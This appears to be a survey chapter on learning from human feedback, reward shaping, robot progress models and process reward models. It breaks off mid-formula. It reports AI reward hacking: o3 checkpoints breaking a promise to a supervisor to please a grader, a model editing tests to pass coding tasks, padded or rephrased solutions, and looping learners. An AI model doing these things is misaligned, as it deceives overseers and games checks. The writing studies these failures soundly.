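A scripted dog can't exploit people's praise, so Ho and colleagues used live algorithms as the learners in their 2019 paper's three experiments, each with 180 people. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two were action-signalling. The learners appeared as dogs in two experiments and, in the third, as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

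People taught every algorithm to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling ones reliably learned to finish the task. The reward-maximising ones tended to stay outside the house and repeat cycles of steps that earned praise. Among these, the algorithms that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding such cycles. People did not reduce their praise for the early steps when the learner exploited it. A simulated teacher did teach all six algorithms to finish the task, by punishing wrong steps and rewarding only arrival at the house.

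The experiments show how people give praise, but Ho and colleagues leave open how real dogs and children interpret it. They also point out that interpreting praise as a message and as a reward can overlap. Praise probably works as a sign of correctness partly because it is pleasant, and few people would expect a learner to take an electric shock as a sign of being correct.

A learner who treats praise as information can also keep applying the lesson after the praise stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After he graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work, but the student keeps writing clearly. If he had wanted only the praise, he would have had no reason to continue.

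### TAMER: predicting the trainer's judgement

An engineer can prevent positive reward cycles by making the learner ignore future praise. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did this with TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER learns to predict the feedback, H(s, a), that the trainer would give for each action in each situation, and immediately takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the update after feedback h is

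H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η × (h − H(s, a))

where η is the step size. If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER changes nothing, because she may have looked away.

TAMER assumes that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. If she praises a move in the puzzle game Tetris because it leaves room for the next piece, the learner doesn't have to work out that benefit for itself, but it must still identify which move she meant. In a simulated driving task called Mountain Car, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. TAMER therefore assumed that feedback referred to an action taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier and divided the credit among the actions in that window.

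Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines per game. The automatic methods that Knox and Stone compared cleared at most five by then. But the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, while most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their program further. *Deep TAMER* (2017) tested a version of the method with a neural network, which learned the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes of human training. Most of the trained programs beat the people who had trained them, so a trainer's skill doesn't have to limit the learner.

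Knox and Stone later tested how far ahead a learner should look when it does treat human feedback as reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they found that in tasks with a goal, the learner had to discount future feedback heavily. People give more praise than punishment, so a learner that gives too much weight to future feedback can collect more reward by repeating a cycle of actions than by reaching the goal.

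### COACH: praise for doing better than usual

TAMER works best if a given action always earns the same feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that people's feedback changes, because trainers expect more as a learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. In the first two rounds, participants watched the dog behave badly, acceptably or well. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

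MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity that RL researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a and then following the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions this policy would choose. Suppose walking through the garden is worth 0, the slow route 5 and the fast route 10. For a dog that always walks through the garden, the slow route has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5, so it deserves praise. Once the dog always takes the fast route, the slow route has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. When a dog already does the right thing every time, the advantage of doing it again is 0, which would explain why people praise a trained dog less.

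The formula explains why the sign of the feedback changed, but not all the numbers. A dog that repeats acceptable behavior has an advantage of 0, yet people punished it at least as harshly as the dog that had got worse. They may have expected the first dog to improve.

The algorithm built on this idea is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It uses the feedback f directly to change the policy's parameters θ:

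θ ← θ + η × f × ∇log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, so praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Many RL algorithms use the same rule but estimate the advantage from rewards, whereas COACH gets it from the trainer's feedback. If that feedback equals the advantage, training converges to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also gives credit to earlier actions. But the trainer can only judge the advantage by watching what the learner does, so she may get it wrong.

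MacGlashan and colleagues used both algorithms to train a small wheeled robot to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. To demonstrate this, the researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

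This happens because TAMER's update rule moves its prediction for an action toward the reward that action receives. Suppose TAMER predicts 5 for staying still and 3 for driving forward, and the single reward is worth 1. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying still becomes 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the 3 for driving forward. The praise lowered the prediction because it was smaller than TAMER had predicted, whereas in COACH any praise makes the action more likely.

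This comparison favoured COACH because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew which methods the algorithm supported. TAMER's tests used ordinary people, some of whom couldn't program. COACH also has to be adjusted to its trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of just over a second worked for its trainer and task, compared with 0.2 seconds for the robot.

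### Language models and their graders

When developers train a language model with RL, an automated grader often gives the rewards instead of a person. It scores the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what models believe about the grader.

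They first wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. In another set, the preferences are reversed. They then trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how often the copies used the style:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

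A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences. The documents have to contrast these preferences with someone else's, because a model given only the grader's may infer that users share them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

As a check, they applied the method to models they had trained to please a grader, users or the developer's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of four tests.

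They then tested four stages of one RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the later stages differed much less from the earlier ones. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

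In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if they said the reverse. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result.

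Training that rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the trained model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues warn that their evidence about the course of training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks.

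Like the circling dog, these models pursue approval even when it leads away from what the teacher wanted. But the dog goes wrong because praise for separate steps adds up. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking comes mainly from RL that scores outcomes, and a model that gets a single score at the end can't accumulate rewards for separate steps.

In one respect, the late o3 model was closer to the action-signalling learner, because it acted on a belief about what the grader would reward. That learner does well in the dog experiments because the person giving feedback is also the one whose wishes matter. A grader only stands in for the developers, so a model can understand what the grader rewards and still do something the developers would object to, much as a model trained on comparisons can learn that people choose flattery. Interpreting praise as a message is therefore safe only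 if the learner considers what the developers meant. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between what a model thinks the grader rewards and what it thinks its developers want during training, since a sudden rise might reveal that the grader is rewarding the wrong thing by the model's own account.

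## Telling a learner how far along it is

A learner who gets praise for a step can earn it again by going back and repeating the step, as the virtual dogs did. If the teacher instead reports how much of the task is done, the learner gains nothing by going back, because that lowers the reported progress. But unlike praise, a progress report doesn't tell the learner how well the work is going. A cook can be nearly finished with a sauce that has gone wrong, or can have made an excellent start on one that needs another hour.

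### How much is done and how well it is going

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, tested whether people can report a robot's progress as a number, defined as the percentage of the task that is complete. Ideally, this number depends on the state the robot has reached, not on how it got there. Raters know what the start and finish look like, so they can measure progress against two fixed points, which ordinary scores lack.

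The researchers recruited 76 people online to watch recordings of a robot arm. Each person gave either progress or an ordinary rating of how well the robot was doing, also from 0 to 100. In the longest task, 36 of them watched the robot make tea in five different ways. Their average ratings at the last step were:

| What the robot did | Progress | Ordinary rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
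| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Dropped the cup at the start | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The robot that dropped its cup at the start completed one of the six parts of the task, and its final progress was 23. Yet its final ordinary rating was 91, nearly as high as for a faultless performance. People had apparently rated its latest movements, which went well but no longer served any purpose. When the robot instead let the cup drop harmlessly onto the table, its final ordinary rating was only 63, while its progress was 89, about the same as for the faultless performance.

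That doesn't make progress the better rating. A robot's owner would want to know if it is rough with cups, and a learner that receives only progress ratings isn't rewarded for being gentle.

The other 40 people judged three simpler movements. Those who gave progress feedback took about 22 minutes, compared with about 23 for those who gave ordinary ratings, and the two groups reported similar workloads.

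Yu and colleagues then asked 40 passers-by in the lobby of a university building, none of them familiar with robots, to pour a topping onto ice cream by steering a robot arm with a game controller. Each person watched a replay of their attempt, which paused ten times for them to give both ratings. Progress ratings varied much less from person to person than the other rating, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 compared with 25.5. Of the 40 attempts, 34 succeeded, but many included movements that an efficient robot would leave out. Fourteen people shook the jar to check the grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check the aim. Behaviour cloning would copy the shaking, but a progress rating shows that it neither advanced the task nor set it back.

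Every failed attempt ended with a progress rating below 90, while the successful ones averaged 98.8. The researchers took the threshold of 90 from the online study, where the tea with the dropped cup averaged 89, which the same rule would count as a failure. Progress ratings separate finished tasks from unfinished ones well, but there is no exact cutoff.

Yu and colleagues suggest that these progress ratings could expose reward hacking, though they did not train a robot on them. A cleaning robot that earns a reward for every room it cleans might throw dirt back into a clean room and clean it again, but its ratings would show no overall progress. Using progress as the reward takes more care.

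### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

The obvious approach is to give a bonus for moving in the right direction. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

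Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory behind the remedy, illustrates the problem with a line of four positions with the goal at the end. Each step has a reward of −1, which encourages the learner to hurry, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the learner also gets a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward gives it 2 and a step back gives it −1. It therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Adding a penalty of 3 for each step back brings the round trip to 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

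Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule, known as potential-based shaping. The engineer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The share of the task that is complete is a natural choice. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one.

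Suppose the learner passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until the task ends at s_T. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second bracket also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes, and so on. Only the two ends are left:

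γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the engineer sets the potential at the end of the task to 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The extra rewards therefore change the total by the same amount for every route from s₀, whatever its length, so the best route stays the best. The same is true from any other situation s. The value of each action there changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which doesn't alter the order of the actions.

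The dog's path to the house has four steps. The starting tile has a potential of 0, the next three tiles have potentials of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and γ is 1 to keep the sums simple. If the dog steps forward from the start and then back, it earns 1/4 and loses 1/4. The long loop through the garden starts and ends on the same tile, so it also earns a total of 0, whatever potential the garden tiles have. When the dog enters the house, the potential falls from 3/4 to 0, so the dog loses the 3/4 it has collected. It still needs a treat at the door to make going in worthwhile. The extra rewards come before the treat, which makes learning easier, but they add nothing to the total.

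Small changes to the formula remove the guarantee. If the discount rate is 0.9 and the engineer leaves out the γ, each step earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A dog that steps forward gains 0.25, and when it steps back a moment later it loses only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, which leaves it with a small net gain. If the dog received its progress as a reward at every step, it would earn even more by standing outside the door at 3/4 and never going in. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward is safe unless the engineer knows more about the task.

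Because the terms cancel for any potential, even a badly mistaken one can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential of each situation were the total reward the learner could still earn from there, because the learner could then judge an action by its immediate result. The share of the task complete is only a rough substitute for that total. A real robot may get half an hour of practice, which is rarely enough to reach the best policy, so a misleading potential can leave it much worse off despite the theorem.

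### Progress models for robots

People can't rate a robot's progress at every moment of its practice, so engineers have built models that do. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 models that evaluate robot behaviour, many of which estimate progress. Developers of language models score the steps of written solutions for similar reasons, as the next section explains.

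*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual designs for progress reward models. The model receives images of the robot at work and a sentence describing the task, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Some models also receive a picture of the finished task or a whole demonstration, which can specify physical details that the sentence leaves out. Many take in the video so far, because a single picture can be ambiguous. For example, a kettle on its stand looks much the same before and after pouring. The most common output is a single number, which for progress usually runs from 0 to 1.

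An engineer can use this number as the potential in the shaping formula, to weight demonstrations so that a learner copies more from the moments that moved the task forward, or to detect trouble while the robot is working. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes a recovery system that steps in when progress has stayed flat for several steps, or when it has not passed its previous peak for a long time. The second test catches a robot that moves back and forth without advancing the task.

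To train a progress model, engineers need recordings with a number attached to each frame. The easiest way to get these numbers is from elapsed time. If a successful recording lasts 20 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds gets the label 0.25 and the last frame gets 1.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. It gives an existing vision-language model the video so far, with a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True". An earlier method showed a model the frames in shuffled order and asked it to give each one a completion percentage. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 497 successful recordings, using the same open model with 8 billion parameters. The percentages had a correlation of 0.32 with the true order of the frames, and the probabilities had a correlation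 of 0.94. Robometer, a model other researchers trained on about a million robot recordings, reached 0.86.

*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to first list the remaining actions and then estimate progress. After writing "pick up the lid, close the jar", the model should be less likely to estimate that the task is 95% complete. On data similar to its training data, its progress estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the order of the frames, compared with 0.55 for the best of four general-purpose models.

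### When elapsed time stands in for progress

Liang and colleagues point out that on successful demonstrations, any score that rises with time passes this test. A clock's readings would have a correlation of exactly 1, higher than any of these models' scores. The test can't show whether a model recognises when a robot has stalled or undone its work. Chen and colleagues accept that order alone proves little, and also check that their scores change when they pair a video with the wrong instruction.

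A model trained on elapsed time can learn to raise its progress estimate as time passes, whatever the robot does, and this does the most harm when the robot makes a mistake. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a cup from a table to a shelf when the cup slips and falls back onto the table. The drop sets the task back, but the model might estimate progress at 0.60 just before it and 0.62 just after, and the shaping formula would then reward the robot for dropping the cup.

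Adding recordings of failures doesn't help if progress is still labeled by elapsed time, because the labels keep rising during a failure. Some researchers play successful recordings backwards so that the labels fall. This teaches the model that progress can fall, but a reversed recording shows a gripper carrying a cup back to the table, which looks different from a cup slipping out of the gripper.

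Feng and colleagues write that "time is not progress". They divide each recording into parts, give each part a share of the total progress, and spread that share over the frames according to how much the picture changes. The progress label then hardly changes while the robot stands still. But the formula only adds changes, so the label can't fall when the robot undoes its work.

In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test on which a model would do badly if it judged progress only by elapsed time. The task is unfinished at the end of 60% of the test's 1,101 recordings, usually because the robot failed, but sometimes because the researchers cut a successful recording short. The shortened recordings expose models that give 100% to the end of any video. Human reviewers checked the progress label on every frame. Robometer placed the final state in the correct third of the scale for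 55% of the recordings, with an average error of 23 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so for 81%, with an average error of 12 points.

Liu and colleagues' own model treats a demonstration as a ruler. A person picks several frames from one successful recording and decides how much progress each represents. This removes an ambiguity in the task itself, since one person might say that touching a drawer is 20% of closing it and another might say 60%. The model compares the current picture with the chosen frames and spreads its probability π over them. Its estimate is the weighted average

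progress = Σ π_i p_i

where p_i is the progress that the person assigned to frame i. Suppose the frames stand for 0, 25, 70 and 100%, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the second and 0.7 to the third. The estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 56.5%. The larger of two versions placed 79% of final states correctly and had an average error of 10 points, after training on only about 16,000 recordings.

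The comparison with Robometer was uneven. Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra both saw the reference frames, while Robometer saw only the instruction, as it was built to do. The procedure that produced Yuheng's training labels also produced the first draft of the test labels. A second copy of Yuheng, which Liu and colleagues trained on elapsed time, offers a fairer comparison. It had the same design and the same kind of ruler, and its error was about twice that of the original.

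### What a setback costs

Once labels can fall, someone has to decide how far. Researchers have given several different answers.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, divide a long task into K parts of equal weight. If the robot has finished k parts and completed a fraction p of the next one, its progress is

(k + p) / K

Their example is a model aeroplane that takes nine steps to assemble. A robot that has finished six steps and is halfway through inserting a screw is at 6.5/9, or 72%. If it drops the screw, p returns to 0 and progress falls to 6/9, or 67%, but the robot keeps credit for the wing it has already attached. The formula assumes that finished parts stay finished, so it would overestimate progress if the wing came off while the robot was inserting the screw.

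To produce these labels, people mark where each part ends and which stretches went badly, and a program calculates the numbers. In a test with 12 annotators, this took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for scoring progress directly. Reviewers also accepted 90% of the annotations without changes, compared with 76% of the direct scores. So people seem to find marking events easier than giving numbers of any kind, even though they find progress no harder to give than another rating. When Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on these labels, its progress estimates became more consistent on both assembly tasks they tried, which suggests that much of the trouble came from the labels rather than the model's design.

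Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, gradually lower the progress label for as long as a mistake lasts, at most as fast as it was rising before. If progress was rising by one percentage point per second and the robot spends six seconds on the mistake, the label falls by at most six points. The decrease depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it destroys, so the label falls only slightly if the robot drops a bottle and quickly picks it up. They released 3,156 recordings with mistakes marked frame by frame, but every recording ends in success.

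Their model also handles pictures that fit two stages of a task. In one of their tasks, the robot turns a parcel over, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. A model that can't distinguish the beginning from the end might average the two and output 50%, when the true progress is near 0% or near 100%. Theirs keeps both possibilities and picks the one closer to its previous estimate.

Nie and colleagues avoid putting a number on the loss. People may not know how much progress a dropped cup represents, but they can agree that it is less than before the drop, and less than after the robot has picked the cup up again. The model still learns its scale from elapsed time in clean, successful recordings. For a setback followed by a recovery, training adds a penalty of

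[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²

whenever the sum in the brackets is positive. Here p is the model's score during the setback, p_before and p_after are its scores before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a margin. Suppose these two scores are 0.60 and 0.66 and the margin is 0.05. If the model gives the dropped cup 0.62, the penalty is 0.07², and training pushes the score down. At 0.55 or below there is no penalty. The method resembles training on human comparisons, except that each comparison is between two moments of the same attempt, so it shows where the robot lost ground.

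This approach has the most direct evidence from robot training. Nie and colleagues used their model's scores as the potential for shaping and kept a separate reward for completing the task. In 40 simulated tasks, shaping raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points over the completion reward alone. On real robots with 30 minutes of training, the average success rates were:

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
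|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Completion and Robometer's progress | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Completion and Event2Reward's progress | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Robometer learned its progress scale from elapsed time, and its scores still helped. Elapsed time is evidently a usable guide when the robot makes progress through most of an attempt. It worked much less well for insertion, where a robot often has to try several times. In separate tests, Nie and colleagues found that using time labels and comparisons together produced better policies than using either alone.

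### How accurate a progress model has to be

Progress models still track elapsed time more than they should. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models that judge robot behaviour, using 1,117 videos of real robots. They looked for cases where the task has not advanced despite the usual signs of progress, such as when an arm moves without having any effect, an object ends up in the wrong place, or a finished step later comes undone. The best models' final scores ranked attempts well enough to select the good ones. During an attempt, however, scores tracked how far the robot had got through its movements more closely than what it had achieved. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view.

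These errors matter less when an engineer uses the model to pick the best of ten recordings than when a policy trains on its scores. To pick the best recording, the engineer only needs the model to put them in the right order, and the recordings don't change in response to its mistakes. A policy trained on the scores can drift towards whatever the model overrates. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a robot against a fixed reward model made it succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

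Potential-based shaping offers some protection, because errors in the potential cancel by the end of the task. But this protection requires another reward that depends on whether the task is really complete. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues used changes in predicted progress as the only reward. More accurate progress models produced better policies, but a robot trained this way can earn as much for a screw that only looks inserted as for one that is.

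## Graded steps and rubrics for language models

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If his teacher marks only the answer, he gets full credit and may cross out digits in the next fraction too. She can prevent this by marking each line of his working. For an essay, which has no single answer to check, she can give her pupils a rubric that lists what she will look for. Developers of language models have turned both practices into training signals, which carry more information than a single mark. But the marker is usually another model, and the model being trained can gain reward from the marker's mistakes.

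### Marking each line

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared marking steps with marking answers on grade-school word problems. A language model wrote its solutions one step per line. People marked the first line with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lines before it counted as correct and all others as incorrect. The researchers used 9,856 of these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They also trained an outcome reward model on labels that showed only whether the final answer was right.

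A model trained only by marking its final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, about as many as a model that imitated human solutions (22.3%). But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% of the answer-marked model's had a mistake in the working, compared with 11.4% of the imitating model's. Imitation followed by RL with the process reward model reduced this to 3.8%.

The outcome reward model did just as well in the same role, at 3.4%. Its scores matched people's marks for individual steps better than they matched the outcome labels it had trained on, perhaps because the easiest way to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer is to check the steps so far. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea. A model judges every step of a solution and then the final answer, and earns a reward only if it is right about the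 answer. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of spotting wrong steps. It beat much larger models, such as GPT-5.4, that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current process reward model rated highly, since each contained at least one step the model had misjudged. In a smaller experiment, one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

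The process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90, but if one drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.09. The scores were used to choose the best of many attempts at a problem, not to train a policy. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 attempts at each, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model's choice and 61.3% for the most common answer.

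### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Having people mark every step of a solution is expensive, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. The usual method, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), is to cut a solution off after a step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports 1.5 million labels produced this way. These labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a partial solution, not whether the last step is correct.

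As rewards in RL, such labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%, according to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that a step should earn the change it makes in the chance of success:

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

Here s is the solution so far and a is the next step. A second model μ, called the prover, continues the solution. V_μ(s) is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer from s, and Q_μ(s, a) is its chance after step a is added. The difference, Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s), is the step's advantage. COACH took the advantage from a trainer's praise, but here it is calculated from the prover's success.

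Suppose the prover continues a half-written solution 20 times and gets the right answer 6 times, so its chance of success is 0.3. With one more line in place, it succeeds 10 times out of 20. That line scores 0.2 because it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5. The next line correctly restates what the problem asks for, but it scores 0 because the prover still succeeds half the time. An arithmetic slip then lowers the chance to 0.1 and scores −0.4. The wrong final answer lowers it to 0 and scores −0.1.

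An outcome reward would give this whole solution 0 and discourage every line equally, including the useful one. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each line with its own change in the chance of success, so training can reinforce a good line even in a failed solution. They add this credit, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary outcome reward. Before that scaling, the step rewards add up to −0.3, the final result minus the chance at the start, because the chances in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

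Rewarding a step by the prover's chance of success itself gives credit to useless steps. A strong prover might solve a problem 90% of the time, so a line that only restates the problem would earn 0.9. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, their model began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Asked how many ways there are to choose a committee of 4 from 25 members, it restated the question and wrote down the right formula, but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

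The choice of prover also matters. A very weak prover fails whatever the last step was, and a very strong one recovers from anything, so in both cases the change is close to zero. Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary RL already takes the policy's own advantages into account. A simple alternative is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance becomes

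1 − (1 − q)^K

A step that raises q from 0.05 to 0.10 scores 0.05 with one attempt and 0.16 with four. But with 32 attempts, a step from 0.3 to 0.5 scores almost nothing, because the chance of at least one success is close to 1 both before and after it. In tests where the step scores guided a search for solutions, four attempts worked best.

For RL, the researchers trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Adding step rewards made both about 7 percentage points more accurate than outcome rewards alone, and they needed a fifth to a sixth as much training data to reach the same accuracy. For both, the best prover was the smaller model before RL. A teacher weaker than the learner can therefore be useful, as long as it can tell the learner's good steps from its bad ones.

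### Strong reasoning from final answers alone

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could improve a lot without any of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that earned one reward if its final answer was right or its program passed the tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. On a mathematics competition for American secondary-school pupils, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

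The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because the policy learned to exploit them in long training runs and retraining them was costly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, adds two reasons for abandoning process reward models: outside tidy mathematics, it is hard to define a single step and hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.

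As in Uesato and colleagues' work, rewarding outcomes left problems in the reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because only the answer counted. For the final R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

The training method explains why final answers were enough. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's advantage was

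(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Right answers then get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of including at least one right answer. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%.

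### When step scores help

This arithmetic suggests that step scores are most valuable where right answers are rare, and some evidence supports this. Setlur and colleagues looked at problems that their starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model solved substantially more of them after training with step rewards than after training with outcome rewards.

Step scores can also keep a model from settling too early on one approach. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested this on data-analysis agents. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's choices lost much of their variety within 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising. With step rewards added, the agent kept exploring and improving, and ended up more accurate.

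Both results are compatible with still checking the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) argues for keeping that check because it is reliable, while a process reward model can be biased or badly calibrated. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) derives step rewards automatically by favouring steps that are likely to appear in successful attempts. It proves that the best policy for these rewards is also the best for the outcome.

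The way step scores are combined also matters, because a model rewarded for their sum can raise its reward by padding its solution. Three steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.2 add up to 2.9, and five more easy steps at 0.9 raise the total to 7.4 without fixing the bad step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can make solutions needlessly long in this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that summing the scores is a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and that using the lowest score instead greatly reduces it. The padded solution would then score 0.2, the same as before the padding.

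### Writing the marking criteria

All these methods depend on a final answer that a program can check. A question about a patient's symptoms or a request for advice often has no such answer. Developers can then use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, working from a reference answer. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a grader could check it without specialist knowledge, and had a label for its importance. The grader, another language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

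r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

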